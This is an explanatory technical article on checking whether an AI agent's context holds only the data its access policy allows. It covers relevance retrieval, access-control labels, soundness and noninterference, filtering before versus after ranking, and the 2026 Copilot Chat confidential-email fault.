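# Checking whether an AI agent sees only the data its policy allows

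## What does an AI agent see, and who decides?

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by calling a large language model repeatedly. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is anything the program can run when the model's output calls for it, such as a web search, a database query or a command that opens a file. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program has to send whatever information about the task so far the model needs each time, as Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026) point out in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts*.

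A model's context is all the text and data it receives in one call. Saying that an agent "sees" a document means only that some of the document's text was in the context of at least one call. Knowledge from training is separate, because it is stored in the model's parameters and an operator cannot filter it according to who is asking when a question comes in.

Companies connect agents to their mail, contracts and personnel files, and few employees are allowed to read all of these. The organisation that runs the agent, called the operator, therefore adopts a data-access policy, a rule stating which items may enter the context, for whom and when. An item may be a whole document, a passage, a database field or an entry in the agent's memory. The viewer is the person or other agent for whom the program assembles the context, or who will see the answer.

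### What goes into a context

The most stable part of the model's input is the system prompt, a fixed block of instructions on the model's role and rules. The program adds the full conversation so far or a summary of it, and a list of available tools. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how tools then add text to this input. The program gives the model each tool's name and parameters. When the model needs a tool, it writes a structured request instead of ordinary prose, and the program runs the tool and includes the result in the next input. If the model requests a customer's record in one call, its context in the next call will contain whatever fields the database returned.

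Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads certain instruction files at the start, and the model finds and opens others with search commands as it works. Memory is text that the agent stored earlier outside the context, such as a to-do list or a fact from last week's conversation. It returns to the context when it seems useful. Tool results and memory can bring restricted material into the context, just as a document search can.

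The program must choose what the model sees, because the context window limits the size of each input and never has room for everything. *Context Compaction Theory* also cites work on "context rot", a decline in the quality of a model's reasoning that begins well before the window is full. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual share of retrieved documents at 20 to 30 per cent of the window, with fresh contents at every step of the loop. When a conversation nears the limit, Claude Code has the model summarise it, then starts a new context from the summary and the five files the agent opened most recently.

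No one decides the whole of what an AI agent sees. The developer writes the instructions, the user asks the questions, a search engine ranks the documents, and the model picks the tools. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a classroom exercise in which a teacher took a working agent apart and traced every component to a decision about context. Different people had often made these decisions at different times. In the software that *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes, one component picks the material for a request and a second trims it to fit before the model receives anything. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) observes that an agent's context changes continually while the agent reasons, calls tools and accumulates results.

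Engineers have no standard way to write down how a given system determines what its model receives, and Peleg Pelc and colleagues set out to create one. They draw three versions of a simple, well-known agent design. One leaves the model's earlier reasoning out of the history, and another puts the list of tools at the end and chooses the tools anew for each question. Ordinary descriptions use the same name for all three, although the model receives something different in each.

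### How relevance retrieval chooses passages

The most common way to select company documents is relevance retrieval, which scores items by their similarity to the request and keeps the *k* highest-scoring ones. This is the central step in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches text from an outside collection and gives it to a model along with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAG has become the default way to give a model knowledge that is not in its parameters.

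Before anyone asks a question, the system splits documents into passages, called chunks, because whole documents are too long to score. OpenAI's hosted search defaults to chunks of up to 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), each overlapping the next by 400, according to its *vector stores* reference. A 2,000-token document therefore yields four chunks, and everything except its first and last 400 tokens appears in two of them.

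An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. The settings OpenAI gives for the file search tool in its assistants product use 256 numbers per passage. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system stores the vectors in an index.

When a request arrives, the system converts it into a vector too, often after rewording it. In an example from OpenAI's retrieval guide, "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" becomes "primary office building height". Tang and colleagues describe a method in which a language model makes up an answer to the question and the system searches with that answer, on the theory that a document looks more like an answer than a question. The text that the system compares with the company's files may therefore contain words that no user typed.

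The comparison itself is a short calculation. For a request vector *q* and a passage vector *p*, the usual score is the cosine similarity

*s*(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖),

which multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two vectors. Vectors that point the same way score 1. OpenAI's guide works through the question "When did we go to the moon?" The sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" shares no word with the question and scores 65 per cent. A sentence about Neil Armstrong scores 43 per cent, and one about eating a delicious moon cake, which a search by shared words would have ranked first, comes last at 28 per cent.

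The system sorts the passages by score and keeps the top *k*. OpenAI's search returns ten results unless the developer asks for more, up to fifty. Its assistants tool adds at most twenty passages to the context and sets the minimum score at zero, so weak passages can still be included when there are no better ones. Many systems also run a keyword search and merge the two rankings, because embeddings handle rare names and identifiers poorly. A reranker, often another language model, may then reorder the candidate passages before the final selection. The program usually pastes the selected passages into the prompt next to the question.

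In an older pipeline, the designer fixes in advance when the system searches. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model decides while it works whether to search, what words to use, which source to search, and when to stop. One question from a user can set off several searches, each worded according to what the previous one returned.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, points out that agent memory systems that rank only by relevance ignore who may see an item on the current turn. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) makes the same point about documents and adds that the application, not the user, chooses which extra text to retrieve. A junior analyst at a bank might ask an innocent question and cause the application to fetch merger papers because they are on the same subject.

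### Access control and labels

Rules about who may read what are much older than language models. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the main kinds. With a reader list (an access control list), a document's owner lists the people who may open it. A role-based system attaches permissions to jobs, so that a manager can open one set of files and an analyst another. An attribute-based rule can combine many facts about the reader, the document and the circumstances. In the guide's example, all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients. Sensitivity labels fit the same scheme, with a rule that compares the document's classification with the reader's clearance. Hu and colleagues regard lists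 and roles as special cases of attribute rules, based on identity and role respectively.

These rules need upkeep. A name stays on a reader list until somebody removes it, and Hu and colleagues warn that users accumulate privileges over time if nobody removes outdated access.

An item's label is the permission data attached to it, whether a reader list or a sensitivity mark. A search engine works on passages, so the system must copy a document's label to every passage cut from it. *Authorization Before Retrieval* lists what each passage should carry: the organisation it belongs to, its classification, the teams, owners and projects connected with it, and anything else the policy may refer to. The search must also use the label. In OpenAI's vector stores, confidentiality is an attribute like language or region, which the developer has to attach to the file and then write into a filter. One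 sample filter in the guide admits a file if it belongs to either of two projects and is marked "top_secret", or if it is in English, so every English file passes, however confidential. The sample only illustrates the syntax, but someone skimming a real configuration could easily see the word "confidentiality" and assume the files were protected.

### A list on one side, a ranking on the other

Unlike relevance, the result of an access rule can be worked out in advance by anyone who has the rule and the labels. OpenFGA, an open-source permission service, provides a function for this. In OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a single call named list-objects returns every document that a user called Alice can read, including those she can open because she has access to a folder several levels up. The call doesn't require knowing what Alice will ask. If the policy also depends on the hour or Alice's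 location, the list can still be produced, but it holds only for a given moment and place.

The policy is a function that takes a viewer (here, Bob) and a time and returns a set of items. Relevance retrieval is a function that takes a request (Bob's question), an index and some settings, and returns a different set. A request that repeats a passage word for word will put that passage at or near the top of the results. Listing in advance what the search might select is therefore not useful, because the list for all possible requests would include nearly everything in the index.

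Bob works for a company that is thinking about closing one of its offices. He is not on the board or in the personnel department. He asks the company's agent about the closure. The index holds six passages, the search scores them as follows, and *k* is 3.

| Passage | Score | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | Board only |
| B | 0.88 | Personnel department only |
| C | 0.84 | All staff |
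| D | 0.79 | Bob's team |
| E | 0.71 | All staff |
| F | 0.40 | All staff |

A search that ignores the last column returns A, B and C as its three results. Bob is not allowed to see two of them, but both are in the model's context when it writes his answer.

The company's policy clearly requires that A and B stay out of Bob's context, but an auditor can't tell from it whether they did. The configuration adds that *k* is 3. Six passages make twenty possible sets of three, sixteen of which contain A or B, and the auditor can't tell from *k* which set Bob's question produced. That depends on the scores, which depend on how Bob (or the rewriting step) worded the request, on the embedding model, and on what the index held at that moment. The index can be out of date. OpenAI's guide warns that search results may still include a file's content for a short period after a developer removes the file.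 If the configuration also contains a filter on labels, before or after the ranking, the auditor knows more, provided that the labels are right and no text bypasses the filter to reach the model.

Bob's answer doesn't help much either. The model may have received all three passages and still written him two harmless sentences about office closures. Liu notes that a model can answer acceptably even when given forbidden input. Citations, if the answer has any, are also limited evidence. According to OpenAI's *File search* documentation, the response by default cites files in its output text but leaves out the search results, which a developer must request when making the call.

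## What exactly is claimed when an operator says the agent sees only permitted data?

When Bob asked about the office closure, the search added two passages to the model's context that he isn't allowed to read. The operator might still say that the agent sees only permitted data, meaning that the answer Bob received contained nothing secret, or that the agent's own account had the right to open every file. Whether the claim is true depends on which items it covers and which set of permitted items they are compared with.

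The admissible set contains the items that the policy allows into a particular context at a particular time. Every other item is forbidden. An exposure occurs when a forbidden item enters the context, whether or not the answer reveals it.

### Soundness, completeness and noninterference

Let *V* be the viewers of one model call, *t* the time and *q* the request. Adm(*V*, *t*) is the admissible set, and Ctx(*q*, *V*, *t*) is the set of items in the context. The plain reading of the operator's sentence is soundness:

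Ctx(*q*, *V*, *t*) ⊆ Adm(*V*, *t*) for every *q*, *V* and *t*.

The operator claims that the context of every call contains only items the policy allows there. Bob's admissible set was {C, D, E, F} and his context held {A, B, C}, so A and B were exposures. That one call is enough to make the claim false.

An agent that never receives any documents is perfectly sound, and useless. The companion property is completeness, which means that the system wrongly excludes nothing admissible. It needs a careful definition, because a search that keeps three passages must leave out most of what Bob may read, and fourth place in a ranking is not a wrong exclusion. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, gets round this by defining completeness for a search with no limit on the number of results. If *M* is the set of items that meet the request's other conditions, such as a range of dates, then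 an exhaustive search must return all of

Adm(*V*, *t*) ∩ *M*.

Liu adds that completeness does not guarantee good retrieval. A complete system can still rank a useful document sixth and keep only the top five.

Soundness and completeness compare the system's behaviour with the policy. Noninterference compares the context with the one that the model would have received if the forbidden items had been different. Take two versions of the store, *D* and *D*′, with the same admissible items and any forbidden items whatever. Noninterference requires

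Ctx(*q*, *V*, *t*; *D*) = Ctx(*q*, *V*, *t*; *D*′).

In words, adding, changing or removing forbidden items leaves the context unchanged. Noninterference is stronger than soundness. If a forbidden item is in the context, deleting it from the store changes the context, so every exposure also breaks noninterference. But a system can break noninterference without exposing anything. Suppose the system fills Bob's three places with A, B and C, then drops A and B because he may not read them. His context holds only C, which is sound. Had the board and the personnel department never written A and B, it would have held C, D and E. Bob gets a less complete answer because of documents he may not read, and anyone who can see how many passages came back can infer that something is being withheld from him.

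Liu distinguishes a weaker and a stronger form of this property. Under slot noninterference, a forbidden item never takes up a place in the search results or the context, so it cannot push out an admissible one. Selection noninterference also requires that forbidden text not affect the scores. The cosine score compares the request with one passage at a time, so other passages do not affect it. Keyword search usually gives rare words more weight and counts rarity over the whole index, so forbidden passages can affect its scores. A common weight is log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of passages and *n* the number that contain the word. Suppose an index has 1,000 passages, of which Bob may read 100, and "Leeds" occurs in two of his and in 198 of the others. Over the whole index, the word's weight is log(1,000/200), about 1.6 in natural logarithms. Over Bob's passages alone, it would be log(100/2),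 about 3.9. The forbidden passages have more than halved the weight of "Leeds", which can change the order of the passages that Bob may read. Removing this influence takes separate statistics for each audience, and Liu's guarantee does not cover it.

### Liu's admission rule

Documents usually come with a written record of who may read them, but remarks that an agent remembers from a conversation do not. Liu's rule bases permission to see a remark on who was present for the conversation.

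The setting is a personal agent that acts for one owner and talks with other people by email, team chat and text message. Everything it learns goes into one memory. When the agent records an item *m*, it attaches an audience, Aud(*m*), made up of the people present at the time, and the owner always belongs to it. Later, an authenticated decision about that one item can add a grant, which names one further exact audience. The authorized audiences of the item, AuthSets(*m*, *t*), are the original audience and any grants in force at time *t*. The rule is then

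Adm(*V*, *t*) = { *m* : Current(*m*, *t*), and *V* ⊆ *A* for some *A* in AuthSets(*m*, *t*) }.

The agent sees an item only if the item is current and at least one of its authorized audiences includes every present viewer. "Current" means that the item's record of origin is complete and that nobody has superseded, frozen, revoked or quarantined the item or anything it derives from.

Suppose the agent's owner is in a group chat with Alice and Bob, and Alice mentions that a deadline has moved to Friday. The next day, in a chat with only the agent, Alice says that she is looking for another job. The agent's memory holds both of these facts and the office's address, which is public.

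| Viewers now | Deadline, told to the group | Job search, told by Alice alone | Office address, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, Alice and Bob | Enters | Stays out | Enters |
| Owner and Bob | Enters | Stays out | Enters |
| Owner and Alice | Enters | Enters | Enters |
| Owner alone | Enters | Enters | Enters |
| Unresolved | Stays out | Stays out | Enters |

If Bob privately asks the agent what Alice is up to, the job search may well be the most relevant item in memory, but it is left out because its audience is only the owner and Alice. The deadline is included because Bob heard it in the group. If the memory kept every conversation separate, the deadline would be left out too.

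Adding a viewer can reduce the data the rule permits but never expand it. Alice's job search stays out of the group chat even when Alice asks, because Bob will see the reply. When the evidence about who is present is missing, stale or contradictory, the system fails closed, meaning it treats the audience as if it could include anyone and permits only public items.

If a grant opens the job search to the owner and Bob, the agent can recall it in the owner's private chat with Alice and in the one with Bob. It can't recall it in a chat with all three, because the system checks each permitted audience separately and neither includes everyone in that chat. The rule also doesn't account for anything that happens outside the agent's channels, so it can block the job search even when Bob has already heard about it from Alice. In the earlier paper, Liu accepted this overblocking, arguing that a system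 that infers from the content who already knows what will sometimes infer wrongly and leak.

Liu proves that the rule gives soundness and policy completeness if the system identifies the participants correctly, its records of where each item came from are right, and every path from memory to the context goes through the check. Liu also found no exposure in a test on 10,000 generated conversation histories. The components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold are its trusted base. If the component that identifies participants mistakes Bob for Alice, even a check that works correctly will admit Alice's secrets to Bob's chat.

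### Reading, processing and purpose

Liu's rule specifies who may receive an item. A company's data-access policy may also contain two other kinds of rule, and people who argue about whether an AI system "had access" to something are often thinking of different kinds.

Reading rights determine what a user may read, whether or not AI is involved. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, relies on these rights. Microsoft states in its documentation that every prompt runs "in the security context of the user" who wrote it. When several people will see an answer, each of them must have the right to read the items used in it.

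A processing rule determines whether the AI may use data that the user is allowed to read. Microsoft sells such rules as part of data loss prevention (DLP), a set of controls meant to stop sensitive information from going where it shouldn't. Its documentation gives the example of a company that bars Copilot from using files labelled Personal or Highly Confidential in its summaries. Employees who have the right to open these files still can. A newer option is unrelated to secrecy. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes how administrators can keep external or untrusted emails out of the material Copilot uses for answers. The option is off by default, so two companies with identical reading rights can have different admissible sets.

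A purpose rule allows only uses that suit the reason someone gave the information. The usual theory here is Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, under which a flow of information is judged by the norms of the setting it came from. Liu's first test suite described each fact in that theory's terms: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information is passed on. Suppose an employee tells the personnel department about a back operation in order to get a better chair. A personnel officer may read the note, and the company lets its AI agent process personnel files. The officer then asks the agent to compare candidates for a promotion, and the note appears in the agent's context. The recipient hasn't changed and no label blocked the note, but this use breaks a purpose rule because the employee gave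 the information only to get a chair.

Purpose is the hardest of these to check because it is a property of the task, and document labels rarely record it. Liu implements only the part of contextual integrity that concerns recipients and leaves norms within one audience out of scope. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) aims to enforce contextual integrity in the document retrieval architecture.

If a policy contains all these rules, an item must pass every one:

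Adm(*V*, *t*) = Read(*V*, *t*) ∩ Process(*t*) ∩ Purpose(task).

Many operators have adopted only the reading rights. Their claim may be true, but it says nothing about the back operation.

### Confidential emails in Copilot Chat

A fault in Copilot Chat in January and February 2026 shows how much these rules can differ. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), some Microsoft customers had set up a DLP rule that excluded every email and document with the Confidential label from Copilot's processing. On 21 January customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising such emails anyway. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seem to have been unaffected. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix to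 its servers and expected to finish by the 24th.

According to The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, the advisory drew little attention until the news site BleepingComputer reported on it two weeks later, possibly because Microsoft had described the problem as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages". Readers could have taken that to mean only that the summaries were bad.

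Microsoft told ITPro and other outlets that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). This claim is about who was allowed to read the emails, and on the known facts it held, because the users had written the emails themselves. *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that the health service in England, whose IT dashboard carried a notice about the fault, told the BBC that processed emails had stayed available only to their authors. The rest of the evidence comes from Microsoft, which did not disclose how many organisations the fault affected, according to Knutsson's *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*.

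The processing rule failed, and confidential emails entered contexts from which the customers had barred them. That is exposure even though the reader of each summary had written the email. Microsoft conceded the failure when it said that the behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience", which is to exclude protected content. It also said that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". This is fair for the access controls. The data protection policies were intact only in the settings. The software ignored them in two folders, so an administrator who inspected the settings in late January would not have found the problem.

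Even when it works correctly, the rule covers less than its name suggests. Microsoft's documentation limits it to emails sent on or after 1 January 2025 and files stored in SharePoint Online and OneDrive for Business. It doesn't cover calendar invitations, the contents of files that a user uploads into a prompt, or items without a label. A change to the rule can also take up to four hours to reach Copilot. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to add a control for some unlabeled items to Cowork, another Copilot tool, in January 2027.

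Because of these limits, the software lets through a Confidential email from December 2024. If the operator's written policy bars Copilot from all confidential email, that email is forbidden, and every summary of it is an exposure. If the admissible set is instead whatever the software lets through, the email is admissible, but so were the emails in Sent Items, and soundness is true by definition. A claim can therefore be tested only if the admissible set comes from the stated policy and not from the program that enforces it.

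### The candidate set, the context, the answer and later storage

An auditor can look for forbidden material in four places, and the results may differ. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in the research literature, where 118 studies of protection for retrieval systems measured quite different events.

The candidate set is what the search considers or returns before the program assembles the context. In the design that OpenFGA recommends, the retriever fetches candidates, the permission service removes those the user isn't allowed to read, and the rest go to the model. Passages A and B could be among Bob's candidates on every call without a single exposure, but they would still have left the store and reached the application, and perhaps its logs. An operator of this system could correctly say that the model never *receives* forbidden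 documents, but not that the agent never *retrieves* them.

Data is exposed to the agent when it enters the model's context. Liu checks the exact context of every attempt to call the model, including retries, because permissions may have changed since the previous attempt. The claim also depends on what counts as part of an item, which has to be settled in advance. Under Microsoft's rule for labelled files, Copilot does not open or use the content, but the item can still appear among the citations in the response. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, also lists citations and titles among the things that still leak. This hardly matters if the user may open the file anyway, but a citation to a board paper called "Closing the Leeds office" would reveal most of the secret to Bob. Liu's direct lookup gives the same "not found" reply whether an item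 is absent or unauthorized, so the reply doesn't reveal that the item exists.

The answer may go to more people than the one who asked. Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* describes agents that check permissions when they retrieve data but not when they post the result where a whole team can read it. If a manager asks about salaries in a team channel, the manager may be permitted to read every item in the context, but the answer may still disclose salaries to teammates who aren't permitted to see them. One remedy is to count everyone in the channel as a viewer before the program assembles the context, as Liu's rule does.

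Later storage covers whatever remains after the call ends, such as a summary in memory or a file that the agent wrote. Forbidden content stored this way could come back later without its label. In *Copilot Created the Document*, Kusenberg (2026) had Copilot turn a Highly Confidential conversation about a fictional acquisition into a Word report, and the report was labelled Highly Confidential without any action on his part. Since July 2026, files that Copilot generates have inherited the highest label found in the data used. The demonstration used one file with synthetic data. It covered only storage, because labelling the output correctly does not keep an item out of the input.

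### Why a clean answer does not prove a clean context

Of the four places, the answer is the easiest to inspect, so many checks look only there. If Copilot accurately summarizes an email, the email's text was almost certainly in the context, which is how customers could discover the fault without seeing Microsoft's code. But an answer with nothing from the email in it, like the two harmless sentences that Bob might have received, doesn't show whether the email was in the context.

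A model receives thousands of words and writes a few dozen, so many different contexts lead to the same answer. An instruction to be discreet, or a filter on the output, can keep forbidden material out of the answer but doesn't remove it from the context. Forbidden material can also influence an answer without appearing in it. If Bob asks whether to renew his season ticket to the office and the agent suggests waiting a month, the answer contains nothing from the board's passage, but the advice may be based on it. The same context may also produce a different answer on the next attempt, or after a follow-up question.

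After Microsoft's fix, Office365ITPros tested Copilot Chat by sending a message labelled Confidential about a fictitious Project Bunny and then asking for information on the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of the marking. That reply doesn't show whether the program withheld the text and told the model only that a labelled item existed, or whether the model read the whole message along with an instruction not to disclose it. Microsoft's documentation states that Copilot does not access the content, which supports the first explanation.

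Inferring exposure from a dirty answer can also go wrong, because the model may have guessed the secret, learned it in training, or found it in a document that Bob is allowed to read. A leaked detail counts as proof of exposure only if the model could hardly have got it from anywhere else.

### What Salesforce's claim covers

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, makes one of the more confident public claims of this kind. It says in *Is Context Engineering the Key to Autonomous AI Agents* that when one of its Agentforce agents searches the vector database, the system adds the acting user's credentials to the query, so the search returns only chunks that user has explicit read access to. Salesforce writes that this "architecturally prevents any possibility of privilege escalation via data retrieval".

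With Ret(*q*, *u*, *t*) for the chunks that the search returns to user *u*, the claim is

Ret(*q*, *u*, *t*) ⊆ Read(*u*, *t*) for every *q*, *u* and *t*.

This is a useful soundness claim, because a search that satisfied it would have stopped A and B from reaching Bob. But it covers only the results of one kind of search, while the operator's sentence covers everything in the context. On the same page, Salesforce lists what else goes into an Agentforce context, including conversation history, stored user preferences and web search. The words "via data retrieval" properly limit the claim, but a buyer reading quickly may miss them. If an agent summarised a customer's account last month and the summary is now in its memory, the credentials used for today's search don't affect that summary.

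The claim also covers only the acting user. In a shared channel, the people who read the answer may have fewer rights than the person who asked. The acting user may also not be the person asking, since agents often run under their own accounts. In *Copilot Agent with Salesforce*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, a developer describes connecting a Copilot agent to Salesforce through an account with administrator privileges. Anyone who talked to the agent could then retrieve all the Salesforce data, whatever their own permissions. The connector was Microsoft's, not Agentforce, so this does not refute Salesforce's claim. But a check on the administrator account alone would have passed every time, because that account had permission to read the data.

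The formula covers only read access, not labelled files that the AI must not process or the purpose of the request. The result also depends on what the customer has set up. For Agentforce Coworker, a related product in beta, Salesforce's *Set Object and Record Access Policies for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators that some connected sources receive default access policies automatically, and that they must set object and record policies to control what users see in search results. If an administrator makes these policies too permissive, the search can follow them exactly and still show users data they should not see.

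The phrase "any possibility" is too strong, because Salesforce describes a mechanism but offers no proof or test results with it. The mechanism is sensible, but any architecture can be implemented incorrectly. Microsoft also had a rule that was meant to keep labelled emails out, and a code error disabled it in two folders. Salesforce's description supports at most the claim that the design prevents such escalation as long as the permissions are right and the code works.

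Salesforce does not claim completeness or noninterference, and a buyer should not assume either. It is unclear from the description whether the credentials filter chunks before or after the search selects its *k* results, so Bob might receive three chunks or one.

An operator who wanted to make a testable claim might write: "In every model call by this agent, our written AI-processing rules allowed each item in the context, however it got there, and everyone who will see the answer had the right to read that item at the time of the call." A single forbidden item in any call would prove this false. The claim doesn't cover the purpose for which the data is used, and readers can see that from its wording.

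## How can a search by relevance pick forbidden material?

It is unclear from Salesforce's description whether its search applies the user's credentials before or after choosing the *k* best passages. The order changes what Bob learns about the office closure, even when no forbidden passage reaches the model. Both orders also rely on labels, permissions and an index, any of which can be wrong.

### Filtering before and after ranking

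Let *I* be the set of passages in the index, Adm the admissible set for the call, and top(*k*, *S*) the *k* highest-scoring passages in a set *S*. A system that filters before ranking removes the forbidden passages and fills its places from the rest:

Ctx = top(*k*, *I* ∩ Adm).

A system that filters after ranking fills the places first and then drops whatever the viewer may not read:

Ctx = top(*k*, *I*) ∩ Adm.

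For Bob, *k* is 3 and the admissible set is {C, D, E, F}. The table shows his context under each order, before and after someone deletes the board's passage A and the personnel department's passage B from the index.

| Order | A and B in the index | A and B deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Filter after ranking | C | C, D, E |
| Filter before ranking | C, D, E | C, D, E |

Both orders are sound, but the deletion changes the first row, so filtering after ranking fails noninterference.

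Bob loses passage D, which is open to his own team and might have answered his question, and he has no way of noticing. He may also be able to infer that forbidden material exists. Suppose the agent lists its sources, and Bob asks in turn about closing the offices in York, Hull and Leeds. He gets three sources for York, three for Hull and one for Leeds. A single short list is weak evidence, because a minimum score or a small collection also produces short lists, but a pattern across similar questions is a fair clue that passages were withheld. An auditor can get stronger evidence by putting the same question to a copy of the index without the forbidden passages. If the context changes, the forbidden passages were influencing it.

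The usual repair is to fetch more than the system needs. OpenFGA advises developers who filter afterwards to request two or three times as many candidates as they want to keep. With *w* for the size of this larger window, the rule becomes

Ctx = top(*k*, top(*w*, *I*) ∩ Adm),

which gives the same result as filtering before ranking whenever the window contains at least *k* admissible passages. A window of six covers Bob's whole index and returns C, D and E. Now suppose that the board and the personnel department write six more passages about the closure, all of which score above C. Eight forbidden passages then come first in the ranking. A window of six leaves Bob with nothing, and a window of nine leaves him with C.

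Fetching two or three times *k* passages is enough when forbidden passages are sparse in the results. But a confidential project tends to produce many documents on one subject, and a question on that subject ranks them all near the top. The repair is therefore weakest for the subjects the company most wants to protect. A system could instead keep fetching until it has *k* admissible passages. With an exact search, this gives the same context as filtering first, but the search takes longer when it has to skip more forbidden passages, and a patient user could measure the delay.

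*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) describes how an agent that queries company databases can disclose forbidden information before it runs any query. When a question is ambiguous, the agent may list the customers or projects that the question could refer to. An employee who types "Falcon" and has to choose between a bird-food supplier and "Falcon (acquisition)" has learned about the acquisition. The paper therefore requires the policy to restrict the candidates before the agent displays them. If a question covers both permitted and forbidden data, the agent can refuse, ask the user to narrow the question, or answer from the permitted part and explain that it has done so. The explanation is honest, but it also tells the user that forbidden data exists, so an operator who wants strict noninterference has to omit it.

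### The 86.1 per cent and the zero

Two results on filtering after ranking look incompatible. Liu and colleagues write in their survey of protection for retrieval systems that the common pattern of retrieving first and filtering afterwards "still exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries", a figure they take from Rohith Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026). But Liu tested the same pattern as a comparison in a study of audience-bound memory and found no forbidden item in any context the pattern produced.

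Liu's version ranked the memory's 20 best matches without regard to permission, removed the forbidden ones, and gave the model at most five of the rest. This version and two other filtered designs together assembled 180,000 contexts, none of which contained forbidden material. Without a filter, 82 per cent of contexts did, so a shortage of forbidden material does not explain the filtered designs' result.

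Both figures can be correct if they count different things. A filter that has the right labels and runs before the model call removes every forbidden passage the search returned, so the exposure rate in the model's context has to be zero. A rate of 86.1 per cent could arise if Namboothiri counted the candidate set, if the filter ran only after the model had read the passages, or if the filter made mistakes.

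The first explanation is the most likely. In an overview of the field, Namboothiri defines authorization-first retrieval as treating authorization as "a precondition to defining the semantic retrieval candidate space". By that definition, a search fails if it returns a forbidden passage, even if the program then discards it. Liu's summary of the argument is similar, stating that pipelines that retrieve and then filter expose unauthorized content "structurally", meaning through their design rather than a bug. But this explanation is an inference from the definition. The survey has only one sentence on the result, which doesn't specify where the count took place.

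On that reading, Bob's question belongs among the 86.1 per cent, because A and B were candidates, and also among Liu's clean contexts, because neither passage reached the model. The 86.1 per cent then measures how often a search by relevance finds something forbidden, not how often models receive forbidden text. It would change with the number of restricted documents in the collection and the questions people ask.

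Liu's finding of zero exposure came from a filter that worked from correct labels in generated conversations. It shows that filtering after the search need not expose anything, but it is no evidence about the filters that companies actually run. Filtering afterwards also found 97.2 per cent of the evidence that the viewers were entitled to see, exactly as much as filtering first. However, competing facts could not fill the window of 20 in this test, because even the most difficult histories contained only eight such facts about other people.

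A forbidden candidate can still do harm before the filter removes it. If the permission check comes after a reranker that is a language model, the reranker has already received A and B in its context. They have been exposed in the ordinary sense, even though the model that writes Bob's answer never receives them. Liu attributes to Namboothiri the stricter rule that authorization must come before any learned component, which would rule out this arrangement.

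Forbidden candidates can also stay in the program's working data. *Building Agentic RAG with SpiceDB, LangChain & Weaviate*, a guide from the permission-software vendor AuthZed, describes an agent that keeps a list of all retrieved documents alongside a list of the authorized ones while it works. The design is sound as long as every later step reads the authorized list. A developer who adds a step that reads the full list by mistake could expose every retrieved document.

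A system described as "retrieve, then filter" may check permissions on what the model has written. Auth0, which sells permission services, calls this a common mistake because the model has already received context it shouldn't have. Anyone who reports or buys a filter that works "after retrieval" should find out which model calls come before it.

### The case for each order

OpenFGA's documentation supports filtering either before or after the search, depending on how much the user can read. For a user who can read few documents, it recommends filtering first, which means searching only a list of the documents that user can read. For someone who can read nearly everything in a large archive, that list would be enormous and exclude almost nothing, so the documentation recommends filtering afterwards, which it calls the most common approach. The application then checks each search result with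 the permission service, which accepts up to 50 checks per request by default.

Corkrean (2026), in a talk at the OSS Finance Forum, argued for filtering results after the search because permissions change. Each passage in the index carries only the identifier of its source document. When a search returns a passage, the program looks up the document's permissions in a central system like Zanzibar, Google's authorization service. The index therefore holds no reader list that could go out of date. Corkrean also advises checking many candidates at once, stopping when there are enough good ones, and first applying a coarse filter that takes little compute, for instance by organisation.

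When filtering comes first, forbidden passages never leave the store, so they cannot take up places in the search results, reach a reranker or end up in the application's logs. Liu and colleagues conclude from their survey that checking access late is far riskier than checking it early. They cite Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), who moved the check into the database with row-level security, which withholds individual rows from users who lack the right to see them. Leakage between customers fell from 0.2 per cent to zero over 1,000 queries. An early check is most valuable when several customers share one index. Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out in *Securing the Agent* that cost pressures encourage this sharing. Their design applies the policy when documents enter the index and again when a search runs.

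An operator who claims only that the model never receives forbidden data can justify filtering before or after the search. If the claim also covers what the agent retrieves, or if users must not be able to infer that hidden documents exist, the filter has to come first. Many operators could sensibly do both, filtering on the labels in the index and then checking live permissions just before the model call. The second check catches a label that is too open, but nothing catches one that is too strict, so Bob never gets the passage.

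### Missing, wrong and lost labels

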